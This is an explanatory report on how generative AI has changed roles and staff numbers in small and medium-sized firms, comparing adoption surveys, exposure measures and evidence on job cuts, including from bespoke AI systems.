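# Generative AI and work in small firms: changed roles, lost jobs and the evidence so far

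## What is the difference between changing a role and losing a job?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, that produces text, images, code or audio on request. Large companies were the main users of earlier kinds of AI, but generative AI tools are cheap and need little of a firm's own data, and small businesses have taken them up. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, based on a survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms (SMEs) in seven countries, found that 31% used generative AI in late 2024.

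In role transformation, the tasks, responsibilities or skills of a job change but the job continues. Job loss means that the firm employs fewer people, because it lays someone off or does not replace someone who leaves. Reduced hiring is harder to see because the firm dismisses nobody and only leaves unfilled a post that it would have filled without AI. A bookkeeper who now checks invoices that software has drafted has a changed role. If the bookkeeper retires and the owner does not advertise the post, that is a lost job, even though no one was laid off.

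### Which firms count as small

The size limit varies by source. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Within that group, micro firms have fewer than 10 staff and small firms fewer than 50. OECD business statistics use the same headcounts without the financial test. In the US, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) defines a small business, for research purposes, as an independent business with fewer than 500 employees, so a firm with 400 staff counts as small in American figures but large in European ones.

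By these definitions SMEs account for about 60% of business employment in OECD countries. The share is slightly higher in the European Union, where firms with fewer than 50 people accounted for 48% of employment in 2023 and medium-sized firms for another 15% (Eurostat, 2025). The 2024 figures in The Brussels Times' *Over 33 million companies operate in EU, 99% are small* imply a total of about 64%. In the United States small businesses employ 45.9% of private-sector employees, or 62.3 million people. The American share is lower despite the higher size limit, but the two counts are not quite comparable because the European one also includes owners who work in their own business.

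Of the 36.2 million small businesses in the US, 82.3% have no employees. AI can change the working week of an owner who works alone, but that owner has no staff to lay off. A survey that includes one-person businesses, as the OECD's does, will therefore contain many firms where a layoff was never possible.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks, such as reconciling invoices or answering a customer's complaint. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard model, in which a firm compares the cost of using a worker for each task with the cost of using a machine or software, and picks the cheaper. Workers and software can replace each other within a task, but the firm still needs every task done. A carmaker, for example, can't weld the chassis instead of fitting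 the brakes. When AI gets better or cheaper, the firm moves some tasks to software, and the worker keeps the rest.

Augmentation is the use of AI to help a worker do a task, as when better software lets an accountant finish the same accounts sooner. Substitution is the use of AI to do the task in the worker's place, as when a chatbot answers enquiries that staff used to handle. Technology also creates tasks that did not exist before, which counteracts substitution. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues relay a warning about "so-so automation", software only marginally better than the person it replaces. A firm may still adopt it to save money, but the productivity gain is too small to create much work elsewhere.

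AI that can do one of a worker's tasks does not necessarily replace the worker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In its model, a tool that affects all of an occupation's tasks, such as a customer-service chatbot, lowers demand for that occupation even if the tool is only moderately good. A tool that affects one task out of many, such as a system for filing expense reports, frees time for the other tasks and can raise demand for the worker. Hampole and colleagues tested this on listed US companies with data from 2014 to 2023. A rise of one standard deviation in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14%. With average exposure held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in how unevenly it was spread across tasks raised that share by 8%. The data largely predate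 generative AI and cover no small private firms. But people in small firms probably do more kinds of work than specialists in large ones, and if so, the second effect should matter more for them.

When AI takes over some tasks, the rest may or may not stay together as one job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on work by Garicano, Li and Wu, who distinguish weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower job, but the tasks in a strong bundle depend on one another so closely that the job stays whole. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds the employer's costs. A broad job saves hand-offs between people, but the employer pays a skilled worker's wage for hours spent on simple tasks. AI can make either arrangement cheaper. If it lowers the skill a task requires or shortens the task, a broad job wastes less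 skill. But lower skill requirements also make it cheaper to split the job, because a less skilled worker is paid less while waiting for a hand-off.

Which tasks AI takes over also affects pay. If it does the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer applicants qualify and wages tend to rise, whereas if it supplies the expertise, more people can do the job and the wage premium shrinks. The job survives in both cases, but the change does not always benefit the worker.

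### What AI exposure measures

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. Most policy studies take their scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by a team led from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each work activity that a US government database lists for an occupation, human raters and a language model judged whether a language-model tool would cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. The results were then added up by occupation. On this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half exposed.

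The exposure scores do not show whether an employer has bought the tool or what the employer did with the time saved. They also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed 3.6-fold among them. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Many people in small shops and workshops have jobs like these.

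*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) weights each task in its index by the share of working time it takes, so a daily task counts for more than a yearly one. It also separates tasks that a general-purpose AI tool can speed up directly from tasks that need extra software or changes in the organisation. The first group is probably the relevant one for a small firm with an off-the-shelf subscription and no IT department. The index measures where AI is applicable today, not the share of an occupation that firms will automate.

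### Why higher productivity can raise or lower staff numbers

The number of people a firm needs follows from simple accounting:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

For small changes this becomes:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

If AI raises output per worker by 10%, a firm that sells no more than before needs about 9% fewer workers. If its output grows by 15%, it needs about 4.5% more. This arithmetic holds whatever causes the change, so it cannot predict anything by itself. The dispute is about how much output will change in response to AI.

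Whether a productivity gain leads to job losses depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a firm's only cost is wages and it passes the whole saving on to its customers, so a 10% gain in productivity lowers its prices by roughly 10%. If customers then buy 5% more, the firm needs about 5% fewer staff. If they buy 20% more, it needs about 10% more. Staff numbers stay about the same if the quantity sold grows by the same percentage as prices fall, which economists call a price elasticity of one. Household income also matters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that people who become richer do not necessarily want more fridges but do tend to want more health care, so jobs may be lost in one sector and gained in another.

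A small firm can also grow without cutting prices if its owner has been turning work away because there weren't enough hours to do it. But some of that growth may come at a competitor's expense, and then the job is lost at a firm that never used AI. In the listed companies that Hampole and colleagues studied, highly exposed occupations shrank relative to others in the same firm, while the firms that used AI grew and hired more people in all occupations. The two effects largely offset each other.

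### An invented office

In an invented example, an office manager at a five-person firm works 40 hours a week, including 12 on bookkeeping and 10 on correspondence. AI cuts the bookkeeping time by 40% and the correspondence time by 50%, after allowing for the time spent checking its output.

| Task | Hours before | Saving | Hours saved | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
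| Correspondence | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 18 | none | 0 | 18.0 |
| Total | 40 | | 9.8 | 30.2 |

The saving comes to 9.8 hours, just under a quarter of the manager's week. The firm still needs someone to do the other 30 hours of work, so the manager will probably keep the job but take on new tasks, such as chasing late payments or running the website. To fill the manager's week with the old mix of tasks, the volume of office work would have to grow by about 32%.

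In a firm with 20 clerks who each have the same working week, the same tool frees 196 hours a week, or nearly five full-time posts. Fifteen clerks could do all the remaining work if each worked about 16 minutes longer per week. The saving per person is the same in both firms, but only the larger firm can readily turn it into job cuts. This example shows that larger firms could cut more jobs, but evidence from actual firms is needed to tell whether they do.

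The example also shows that exposure and time saved are only loosely related. Under the halving rule, correspondence counts as exposed and bookkeeping does not, although the tool saves almost the same amount of time on each. A time-weighted score would put the manager's exposure at 25%. If a better tool cut the time spent on correspondence by 90%, the score would stay at 25%, but the hours saved would rise from 9.8 to 13.8.

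A small firm can cut labour in more ways than the example suggests. The owner can reduce the manager's contract to 30 hours, which cuts the manager's pay by a quarter but keeps the headcount at five. When the manager leaves, the owner can advertise a part-time post or divide the remaining 30 hours among the other four, at about seven and a half hours each. A growing firm may also skip its next hire. In PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026), small-business owners were 9.7 percentage points more likely to report skipping full-time hires than laying people off. The firm may also buy less work from people outside it, such as a freelance bookkeeper. Some SMEs told the OECD that generative AI had reduced their reliance on contractors.

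Savings can also add up across people. If each of the firm's five members saved 9.8 hours, the total would be 49 hours, more than one full post. The owner could cut that post only if tasks were easy to move from one person to another. For example, an office manager can perhaps take over a plumber's quotations but not the plumbing work.

### Two ways to count, and what an odds ratio is

A firm-weighted share counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted share counts each firm by its number of workers. For example, nine firms might have 5 workers each and a tenth might have 455. If only the large firm uses AI, the firm-weighted share is 10% and the employment-weighted share is 91%. If only the nine small firms use it, the shares are 90% and 9%. The employment-weighted share does not measure how many people use AI, because it counts all 455 workers at the large firm even if only one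 department has the software.

Whether a study measures changed roles or lost jobs makes a real difference to its figures. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed a US Census Bureau survey that ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and covered employers of all sizes. Among firms that used AI, 26.6% used it for tasks that workers had previously done. Weighted by employment, the share was 14.9%. Part of this gap may reflect how little respondents in large companies can see, rather than less task replacement there, because weighting by employment also raised the share answering "don't know" from 8.1% to 37.0%. On staff numbers, the firm-weighted answers were 2.8% for an increase, 94.6% for no change and 2.6% for a decrease, so task replacement was about ten times as common as a fall in employment.

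Studies that compare groups of firms often report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not. If 10 of 100 firms that use AI cut staff, compared with 5 of 100 firms that do not use it, the odds are 10 to 90 in the first group and 5 to 95 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, which is 2 in this example. When the outcome is common, the two ratios differ more. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other cut staff, the odds ratio is 2.25, but the first group is only 1.5 times as likely to cut staff.

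## What do small employers say AI has done to roles and staff numbers?

Most surveys ask only the firms that use AI what it has done to their staff. Working out how many small firms an answer applies to also requires the share of firms that use AI, and estimates of that share differ widely. About 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025 according to the Census Bureau's business survey, which Allen (2026) compares with other sources in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. A few weeks later, Goldman Sachs reported that 76% of small businesses were using AI.

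### Why adoption estimates run from 18% to 76%

Goldman Sachs drew its sample from its own network. All 1,256 respondents, who answered between 27 January and 4 February 2026, had taken part in 10,000 Small Businesses, the bank's education programme for owners. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner. The network also organises participants to campaign for policies, and the announcement of the results promotes a bill that would have federal agencies teach small firms to use AI. The Census Bureau, which has no product or bill to promote, samples about 1.2 million employers from every industry except farming.

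The Census question is also stricter. It covers only the last two weeks, so a firm that last used ChatGPT a month ago counts as a non-user. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a plumber who used a chatbot to write emails could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*), and the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Even the new wording misses some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms that same winter. Some owners evidently do not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business.

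Weighting by employment widens the gap between the surveys' estimates of AI use. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, and they use AI the most. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives and weights their firms by employment, which gave a rate of 78% in November 2025. When Bonney and colleagues weight the Census answers by employment, the rate rises only from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census and Atlanta figures, although Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted probably explain most of the gap between the surveys. Much of the remaining 46 points may come from who answers and how they read the question. Allen suggests that executives may feel some pressure to report AI use, while Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial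 use.

Payment records avoid the problem of wording, but they cover only the firms whose payments a company can see. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) reports that 12% of small firms with Chase business accounts paid for generative AI in 2025. The bank could not see the use of free tools or of AI features inside other software. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 55.9% of the American firms in data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's count is later and covers more than generative AI, and its customers are probably more digital than a bank's.

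Estimates outside the US vary in the same way. ICSB, the International Council for Small Business, puts AI use among small firms across OECD economies at 17.5% in 2025. An OECD survey of SMEs found a higher rate a year earlier, 31% for generative AI alone, because it counted any use by the respondent or a colleague. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) describes a second OECD survey that found 61%. That survey reached its 2,018 respondents in 12 countries through online platforms, so they were more digital than most SMEs, as Inc. Arabia points out. In the UK, the British Chambers of Commerce and the accountancy firm BDO surveyed more than 1,300 businesses and found 72% using AI, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026).

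| Source | Period | Businesses counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | 2025 | Small US firms with Chase accounts | Payment for generative AI | 12% |
| ICSB | 2025 | Small firms in OECD economies | AI use | 17.5% |
| Allen, Census data | December 2025 | US employers | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| OECD | Late 2024 | SMEs in seven countries | Generative AI, by the respondent or a colleague | 31% |
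| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | US employers, weighted by employment | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 32% |
| Benaich, Ramp data | September 2026 | US firms in Ramp's data | Payment for any AI product | 55.9% |
| Inc. Arabia, OECD data | Late 2025 to early 2026 | SMEs reached through online platforms | At least one AI-enabled application | 61% |
| Business Quarter | Published December 2026 | British businesses in a chambers of commerce survey | AI use | 72% |
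| Goldman Sachs | January to February 2026 | Owners in the bank's programme | Current AI use | 76% |
| Allen, Atlanta Fed data | November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | AI use reported by executives | 78% |

The Census series, published every two weeks, is the best guide to the share of small American employers that use AI, though it probably understates it. The national rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question for the last two of those surveys. The rate barely changed, from 24.6% just before the new wording to 24.2% just after it.

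The most recent rates by firm size come from Willison, who averaged six successive Census surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use hardly varies with size. The smallest firms use it slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees, perhaps because many of them are young, and young firms tend to use AI actively. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

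Comparisons by firm size need care because one active user can be enough for a firm to answer yes. If every worker had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, 23% of five-person firms and 64% of 20-person firms would have at least one user. The Census rates rise far more slowly with firm size. Either AI use clusters in certain firms, or the person who fills in the form reports only the use they know about.

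### What SMEs in seven countries told the OECD

The OECD survey of late 2024, reported by Lane and Ruggiu, is the most detailed source on what small employers think AI has done to their need for staff. It covered more than 5,000 firms, with representative samples in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the UK. Interviewers spoke to the person with the best overview of the firm's technology, often the owner or manager. Ministries in six of the countries and a British research council supported the study, and Ipsos did the fieldwork. The share of SMEs using generative AI ranged from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany.

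Among the users, 65% said generative AI had improved employees' performance. Fewer said it had helped them scale up (35%), compete with larger companies (29%) or increase revenue (26%). A third said it had reduced the workload of staff, or of the owner in a one-person business. Most (83%) reported no effect on their overall need for staff, while 6% reported an increase and 9% a decrease.

Some small firms therefore have less work per person, but few of them say they need fewer people. At least seven in ten of the firms with a lighter workload did not report a lower need for staff, even assuming that every firm that did report one also had a lighter workload. This fits the example of the office manager who saves ten hours a week while the firm still needs someone for the other thirty. The OECD reads the figures as a sign that SMEs prefer to wait before they adjust staffing. Alternatively,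 the firms may have been overworked to begin with and so have no spare staff to cut. A single round of interviews cannot settle which explanation is right, and only the first implies that cuts will follow.

These shares apply to users, who were 31% of the sample. The 9% of users is about 2.8% of all SMEs, and the 6% is about 1.9%.

"Staff need" also differs from headcount. An owner may need fewer hours of bookkeeping and still employ the bookkeeper. Among users that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said that generative AI had helped to compensate for it. If such a firm then stopped trying to fill a vacancy, it could report a lower need for staff with no change in headcount. The 9% could include layoffs, unfilled posts, shorter hours and lighter workloads, and the answers do not show the proportions.

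The survey has less on how roles changed. Its closest measure is the skills employers want, which is only indirect evidence that anyone's job changed. Among users, 20% said that generative AI had increased their need for highly skilled workers relative to lower-skilled ones, and 9% said that it had decreased it. The combined 29% is nearly twice the 15% that reported any change in staff need. Respondents thought that data analysis and interpretation, along with creativity and innovation, had gained most in importance.

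### What American firms told the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau has newer data from a much larger survey, which asked directly about employment. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes questions on AI that were added to the bureau's regular business survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. About 117,000 businesses of all sizes responded. Nine in ten respondents to this survey have fewer than 50 employees, so any result that counts each firm once mostly describes small firms.

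One question, covering the previous six months, was "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?" According to Tabarrok, an economist who analysed the public data, 2.3% of firms answered that employment had increased, 2.0% that it had decreased and 95.7% that it had not changed. The answers were similar across firm sizes, and weighting by employment made little difference. At least 92% of firms reported no change in every sector except information, which includes software and media.

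Bonney and colleagues write that employment decreased in "only 2% of firms". This almost certainly means 2% of firms that use AI, or about 0.4% of all firms, although the wording is ambiguous. If the base were all firms, the 2% would amount to 11% of AI users, a much less reassuring number. The previous round of the same question makes that very unlikely. In the winter of 2023–24, only about 5% of firms used AI, and 5.4% of answers reported an increase or decrease in employment. If those were shares of all firms, practically every AI user in the country would have changed its staff numbers because of AI.

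That is well below the 9% of users in the OECD survey that needed fewer staff. The two surveys differ in country, date and definition of AI, but one would expect a gap in this direction if employers often need less labour without employing fewer people. A British figure lies between the two. In June 2026, 4% of businesses using AI told the Office for National Statistics that AI had reduced their headcount, The Next Web reports.

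A firm with four employees and a firm with 400 can both report a decrease after losing one post, but the smaller firm has lost a quarter of its staff and the larger only 0.25%. Because the question did not ask for numbers, the answers cannot be used to work out how many jobs AI removed or created. The small difference between 2.3% and 2.0% therefore does not show that job losses and gains were nearly equal.

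Tasks changed more often than staff numbers did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. Bonney and colleagues add that the share rises to 91% when it includes firms that augmented tasks but also replaced some or created new ones. Tabarrok reports much lower shares from the same survey: 44% of users said AI supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing.

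The two sets of figures are consistent if the 66% and the 91% exclude AI users who reported no effect on tasks. If the 44% of all users are the same firms as the 91% of those who reported an effect, then about 48% of users reported one. Firms that solely augment tasks would then make up about 32% of AI users, and roughly half of users would have noticed no change in tasks or not known whether there was one. This is an inference from the published shares, but the shares for replaced and new tasks are consistent with it.

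Summaries can also misstate which group a percentage describes. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's version of the abstract, "most firms (66%)" use AI for augmentation, while the Census version has "most users". Since only 18% of firms used AI, 66% of users is at most 12% of firms.

Of the firms that reported that AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it affected only a small number. Over two years, the share that said "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%, and the share that said "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Since 10% of AI users reported any replacement, about 0.7% of all AI users had a large number of tasks replaced.

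Firms' limited use of AI helps to explain why so little had changed. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of users had AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among users of generative AI, 85% used it to write or edit text. Most adopters (64%) changed nothing about the business to use AI, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. Firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report a fall in employment, but they were a minority.

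Roughly 21,000 of the respondents would have been AI users, so the sampling error on the 2% figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. Non-response is a bigger worry, since only about 10% of the businesses in the sample replied. If firms that had cut staff because of AI were half as likely to reply as other AI users, the true share would be nearly 4%, but no one knows whether they were. The figure is also low partly because it covers only six months. If a different 2% of users cut staff in each half-year, about 8% would have done so within two years.

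### What owners told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation

A 2026 survey seems to show far more change. Among small businesses that used AI, 73% said it had affected employees' roles and responsibilities, and 65% said it had influenced hiring and personnel decisions (Fwu and Cosar, 2026). Ipsos interviewed 750 owners and operators online between 19 May and 4 June for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. The sample covered firms with up to 500 employees and excluded sole proprietorships, so unlike the OECD survey, it should contain few businesses with no staff to lay off. Ipsos weighted the answers to match small American businesses by region, industry, size and the owner's gender and minority status.

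An "impact" on roles has no stated size or direction. An owner could say yes because the receptionist now drafts letters with ChatGPT, or because AI has replaced the receptionist. An influence on hiring could likewise mean that the owner hired fewer or more people, looked for applicants who know how to use AI, or used AI to write the job advertisement. So 65% of users can report an influence on hiring and personnel decisions even though only 4.3% of users in the Census survey reported any change in total employment.

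The results on other subjects are another reason for caution. As many owners reported an impact on customers' expectations and behaviour (73%) as on employees' roles, and 70% said AI had changed what they expected of employees' performance. The figures for these very different subjects are all within eight points of one another, so some respondents may be expressing only a general sense that AI matters.

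Ipsos got a lower figure with a more concrete question. It asked employers who saw a mostly positive impact on the speed or quality of work what employees did with the gain, and 38% said they took on stretch assignments or new responsibilities. The employers who were asked made up at least 54% of AI users, since 54% reported a positive impact on speed. Between about 21% and 38% of all AI users therefore described a definite addition to someone's role. This is probably the best available estimate of how often small American employers see AI broaden a job, and it is about half the headline 73%, or less.

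Employers in the same group also reported other uses of the gain: 65% said that employees delivered more or better work, 56% that they used the time for learning, planning or reviewing, 36% that they avoided overtime, and 30% that they used the time for breaks and personal tasks. For hourly workers, less overtime means less pay, even though the role and the headcount stay the same.

The margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for the full sample and wider for AI users. If half of the 750 owners used AI, the margin for that group would be about 6 points. Both margins are small compared with the uncertainty about what "impact" means.

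The foundation belongs to a business advocacy group, and both authors direct work there. Their article says AI changes how work gets done more than it replaces work. It gives no figure for staff numbers, so the survey supports the claim that AI changes work better than the claim that it replaces less of it. Goldman Sachs similarly found that 87% of owners say AI augments employees and does not replace them. That is an opinion about what AI does, and an owner could sincerely hold it after deciding not to fill a post.

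British employers also report new work. According to Business Quarter, 67% of AI users in the chambers of commerce survey said the technology saved employees time, and 45% of businesses (apparently 45% of those using AI) had introduced substantial new activities that AI made possible. These activities could create additional tasks and perhaps jobs, but the published results do not show how many people work on them. The British Chambers of Commerce used the survey to call for government grants to help small firms pay for AI.

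### Losses that owners may not report

An owner who says how AI has affected jobs is judging what would have happened without it. Suppose a design studio lets one of its five employees go in a year when sales are weak and software has taken over the routine drafting. The owner may not know whether AI caused the dismissal. Some owners will prefer to blame the market because it sounds kinder, while others may credit AI because it sounds modern. Neither the OECD nor the Census survey had a group of similar firms without AI to check such answers against.

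The Census question can miss reduced hiring, because a firm that had five employees six months ago and has five now can answer "no change" even if it would have hired a sixth person without AI. The OECD's question about staff need could pick this up, but only if the owner considers people the firm would otherwise have hired.

Surveys also reach only firms that still exist. If a translation agency closes because its customers have switched to ChatGPT, no owner is left to report the lost jobs. The questions about AI's effects go only to firms that use AI, so they miss job cuts at firms that don't use it and lose orders to competitors that do.

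Finally, the answers go out of date quickly. When the OECD interviewed SMEs in late 2024, the typical tool was a chatbot that returned text or an image to the person who asked. AI agents have since become far more capable. They can read an invoice, match it to an order and prepare the payment, work that an employee previously had to supervise step by step. The OECD's 83% figure therefore cannot be applied to firms that use agents.

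Of the AI-using SMEs in the OECD's second survey, from late 2025 and early 2026, 76% were "AI novices" that relied on simple tools for isolated uses, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*, even though the sample was more digital than average. In Goldman Sachs's network, too, only 14% said that AI was fully embedded in their core operations. Most employers in these surveys were therefore describing early and fairly light use of AI, so their answers are weaker evidence about the minority of small firms that have reorganised their work around it.

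## When does AI use in a small firm go with job cuts?

Small firms with bespoke AI, meaning a system built for or adapted to one firm, report job cuts more often than those that use only generic tools such as ChatGPT. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (2026), by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, reports a survey of members of the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, conducted in January and February 2026. About a fifth of the firms with bespoke AI said that AI had reduced their workforce over the previous 12 months, compared with about 3% of those using only generic tools. The gap is large, but it is based on roughly 20 firms that reported a cut.

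### Who counts as a bespoke user

Of the 672 members who responded, 668 answered the question on AI use, and 363 of them used AI. Of those 363, 298 ticked only "generic tools e.g. ChatGPT/Copilot" and 65 ticked "bespoke tools built for our organisation". Bharier and colleagues counted a firm as a bespoke user even if it also used ChatGPT. Respondents decided which label fitted their software.

Some respondents also described what they used AI for. Of the 216 generic-only users who did so, 51 mentioned writing and 24 mentioned administration and operations. Among 44 bespoke users, 10 mentioned administration and operations and only 3 mentioned writing. The paper's examples of bespoke AI include camera-based quality control and specialised systems for industrial maintenance.

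Bespoke AI systems could plausibly lead to more job cuts than generic tools. Hampole and colleagues found that, in large companies, demand for an occupation tends to fall when AI affects most of its tasks, and Bharier and colleagues suggest that bespoke systems do this more often. A system that processes orders from start to finish might take over most of one clerk's week, whereas ChatGPT might save each member of staff only a little time. Bharier and colleagues add that most small firms have less scope than large ones to turn higher productivity into growth and new hiring.

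Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fit this account. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls businesses' use of Claude through their own software "automation-focused". But those businesses are of all sizes, and Anthropic earns money from this kind of use.

### How few firms carry the result

The staffing question, "has your workforce size changed as a direct result of AI?", received 331 answers, or 326 after excluding five "unsure" answers. If firms using only generic AI tools and firms using bespoke ones skipped the question equally often, the percentages correspond to the following numbers of firms.

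| | Generic tools only | Bespoke AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users in the sample | 298 | 65 |
| Clear answers on staffing (estimate) | 268 | 58 |
| Share reporting a cut | about 3% | about 20% |
| Firms reporting a cut (estimate) | 8 | 12 |
| 95% range for the share (estimate) | 1.5% to 6% | 12% to 33% |

Bespoke users were 18% of AI users but accounted for around 60% of the reported cuts. The ranges for bespoke and generic users do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Misjudgement by a few owners would matter more. If six of the 12 bespoke users who reported cuts would have made them anyway, the true share of bespoke users cutting jobs because of AI would be about 10%, a much smaller gap but still three times the generic rate.

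The cuts were also small. The bespoke users who reported a cut chose "slightly", which the questionnaire defined as 1 to 10% of headcount. Read literally, that range excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, because losing one of nine is an 11% cut. A typical AI user in the sample had about 18 staff, so a slight cut there means one job. The 12 cases could therefore amount to little more than a dozen jobs, although a firm with 200 staff could have cut as many as 20 and given the same answer.

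About 21 of the AI users had at least 250 employees, so a few of the 12 cases may not be small firms. About 26 other AI users were sole traders with no staff to cut. Leaving them out would hardly change the comparison. Even if they all used only generic tools, the rate for generic tools would rise only from 3.0% to 3.3%.

Bharier and colleagues then compared firms of similar size, revenue per worker, profit margin, growth outlook, trade, sector and region. The odds of a less favourable answer on staffing were still about 6.5 times as high for bespoke users as for generic-only users. That figure is less reliable than it looks because the model estimates about two dozen effects from about 20 cuts and even fewer increases. The result was nearly the same in versions of the model without the sector categories and in one that dropped firms with missing data.

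The British Chambers of Commerce, where Bharier is head of research, has its own interests here. It runs an AI academy for members and wants tax credits or grants for firms that invest in AI. It announced the results with Atos, an IT company that sells AI services. The headline of the Institute for Social and Economic Research's press release, *Major jump in tech adoption*, includes the phrase "limited headcount impact so far". These interests probably do not explain the finding on bespoke AI, since it does not fit that message well. A publicly funded research centre paid for the academic analysis.

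### Do restructured roles explain the cuts?

Bharier and colleagues propose a sequence in which a firm installs a bespoke system, redefines people's jobs to fit it, and then needs fewer people. The survey has evidence on each step.

Bespoke users had about 3.2 times the odds of generic-only users of having restructured roles because of AI. The paper's summary describes this as "three times more likely", which slightly overstates it. According to the press release, 86% of firms said that job roles had not changed. If that figure applies to AI users, and the other 14% had all restructured some roles, an odds ratio of 3.2 would mean that roughly 11% of generic-only users and 28% of bespoke users had done so. Most bespoke users had therefore probably left existing roles alone. The 14% is far below the 73% in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, which asked only about an "impact"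 on roles.

Restructuring in turn goes with job cuts. Respondents reported whether AI had changed no roles, a few, or most or all of them. Each step up that scale multiplied the odds of a less favourable answer about staffing by about 4.2. Firms that had restructured also had about five times the odds of needing more AI literacy and nearly five times the odds of needing more communication and interpersonal skills. There was no clear difference in the need for technical and analytical skills.

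The evidence that bespoke AI leads to job cuts through restructuring is weaker. If bespoke systems led to cuts mainly because firms restructured roles, the gap between bespoke and generic-only users should mostly disappear when comparing firms that had restructured to the same degree. But the odds ratio only falls from about 6.5 to 6.3. Odds ratios tend to grow when a model gains a strong predictor, which could hide some shrinkage, and the three-step scale is crude. Still, the figures suggest that bespoke AI and restructuring are each linked to cuts, not that one works through the other.

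The order of events is uncertain too. When a 12-person firm cuts a post, the other 11 people have to take on whatever work the software does not do, and the owner could fairly call that restructuring even though the cut came first. Restructuring is also not mainly a sign of a business in trouble. The odds of having restructured were nearly three times as high for firms that expected to grow as for firms that expected no change, and more than three times as high for firms that sold services abroad as for those that did not.

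### Firms where AI does half the work or more

Deeper use of AI does not always go with job cuts. Twelve firms, about 3.5% of AI users, said that AI did at least as much of the organisation's work as people did. Eight put the split at roughly equal, and four said that AI handled most tasks with some human oversight. None of the twelve reported a cut in the past year, compared with 6.2% of the firms where people still did most of the work.

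These firms typically had about seven people, compared with about 18 in the comparison group, and 11 of the 12 expected to grow. Five expected AI to lead them to hire. Bharier and colleagues conclude that they are young or fast-growing businesses that built their operations around AI from the start, so they had few existing jobs to remove. Official British figures also suggest that some small firms use AI heavily. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that, among businesses using AI, 17% of those with fewer than 10 employees used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with at least 250, although large businesses were more often unsure.

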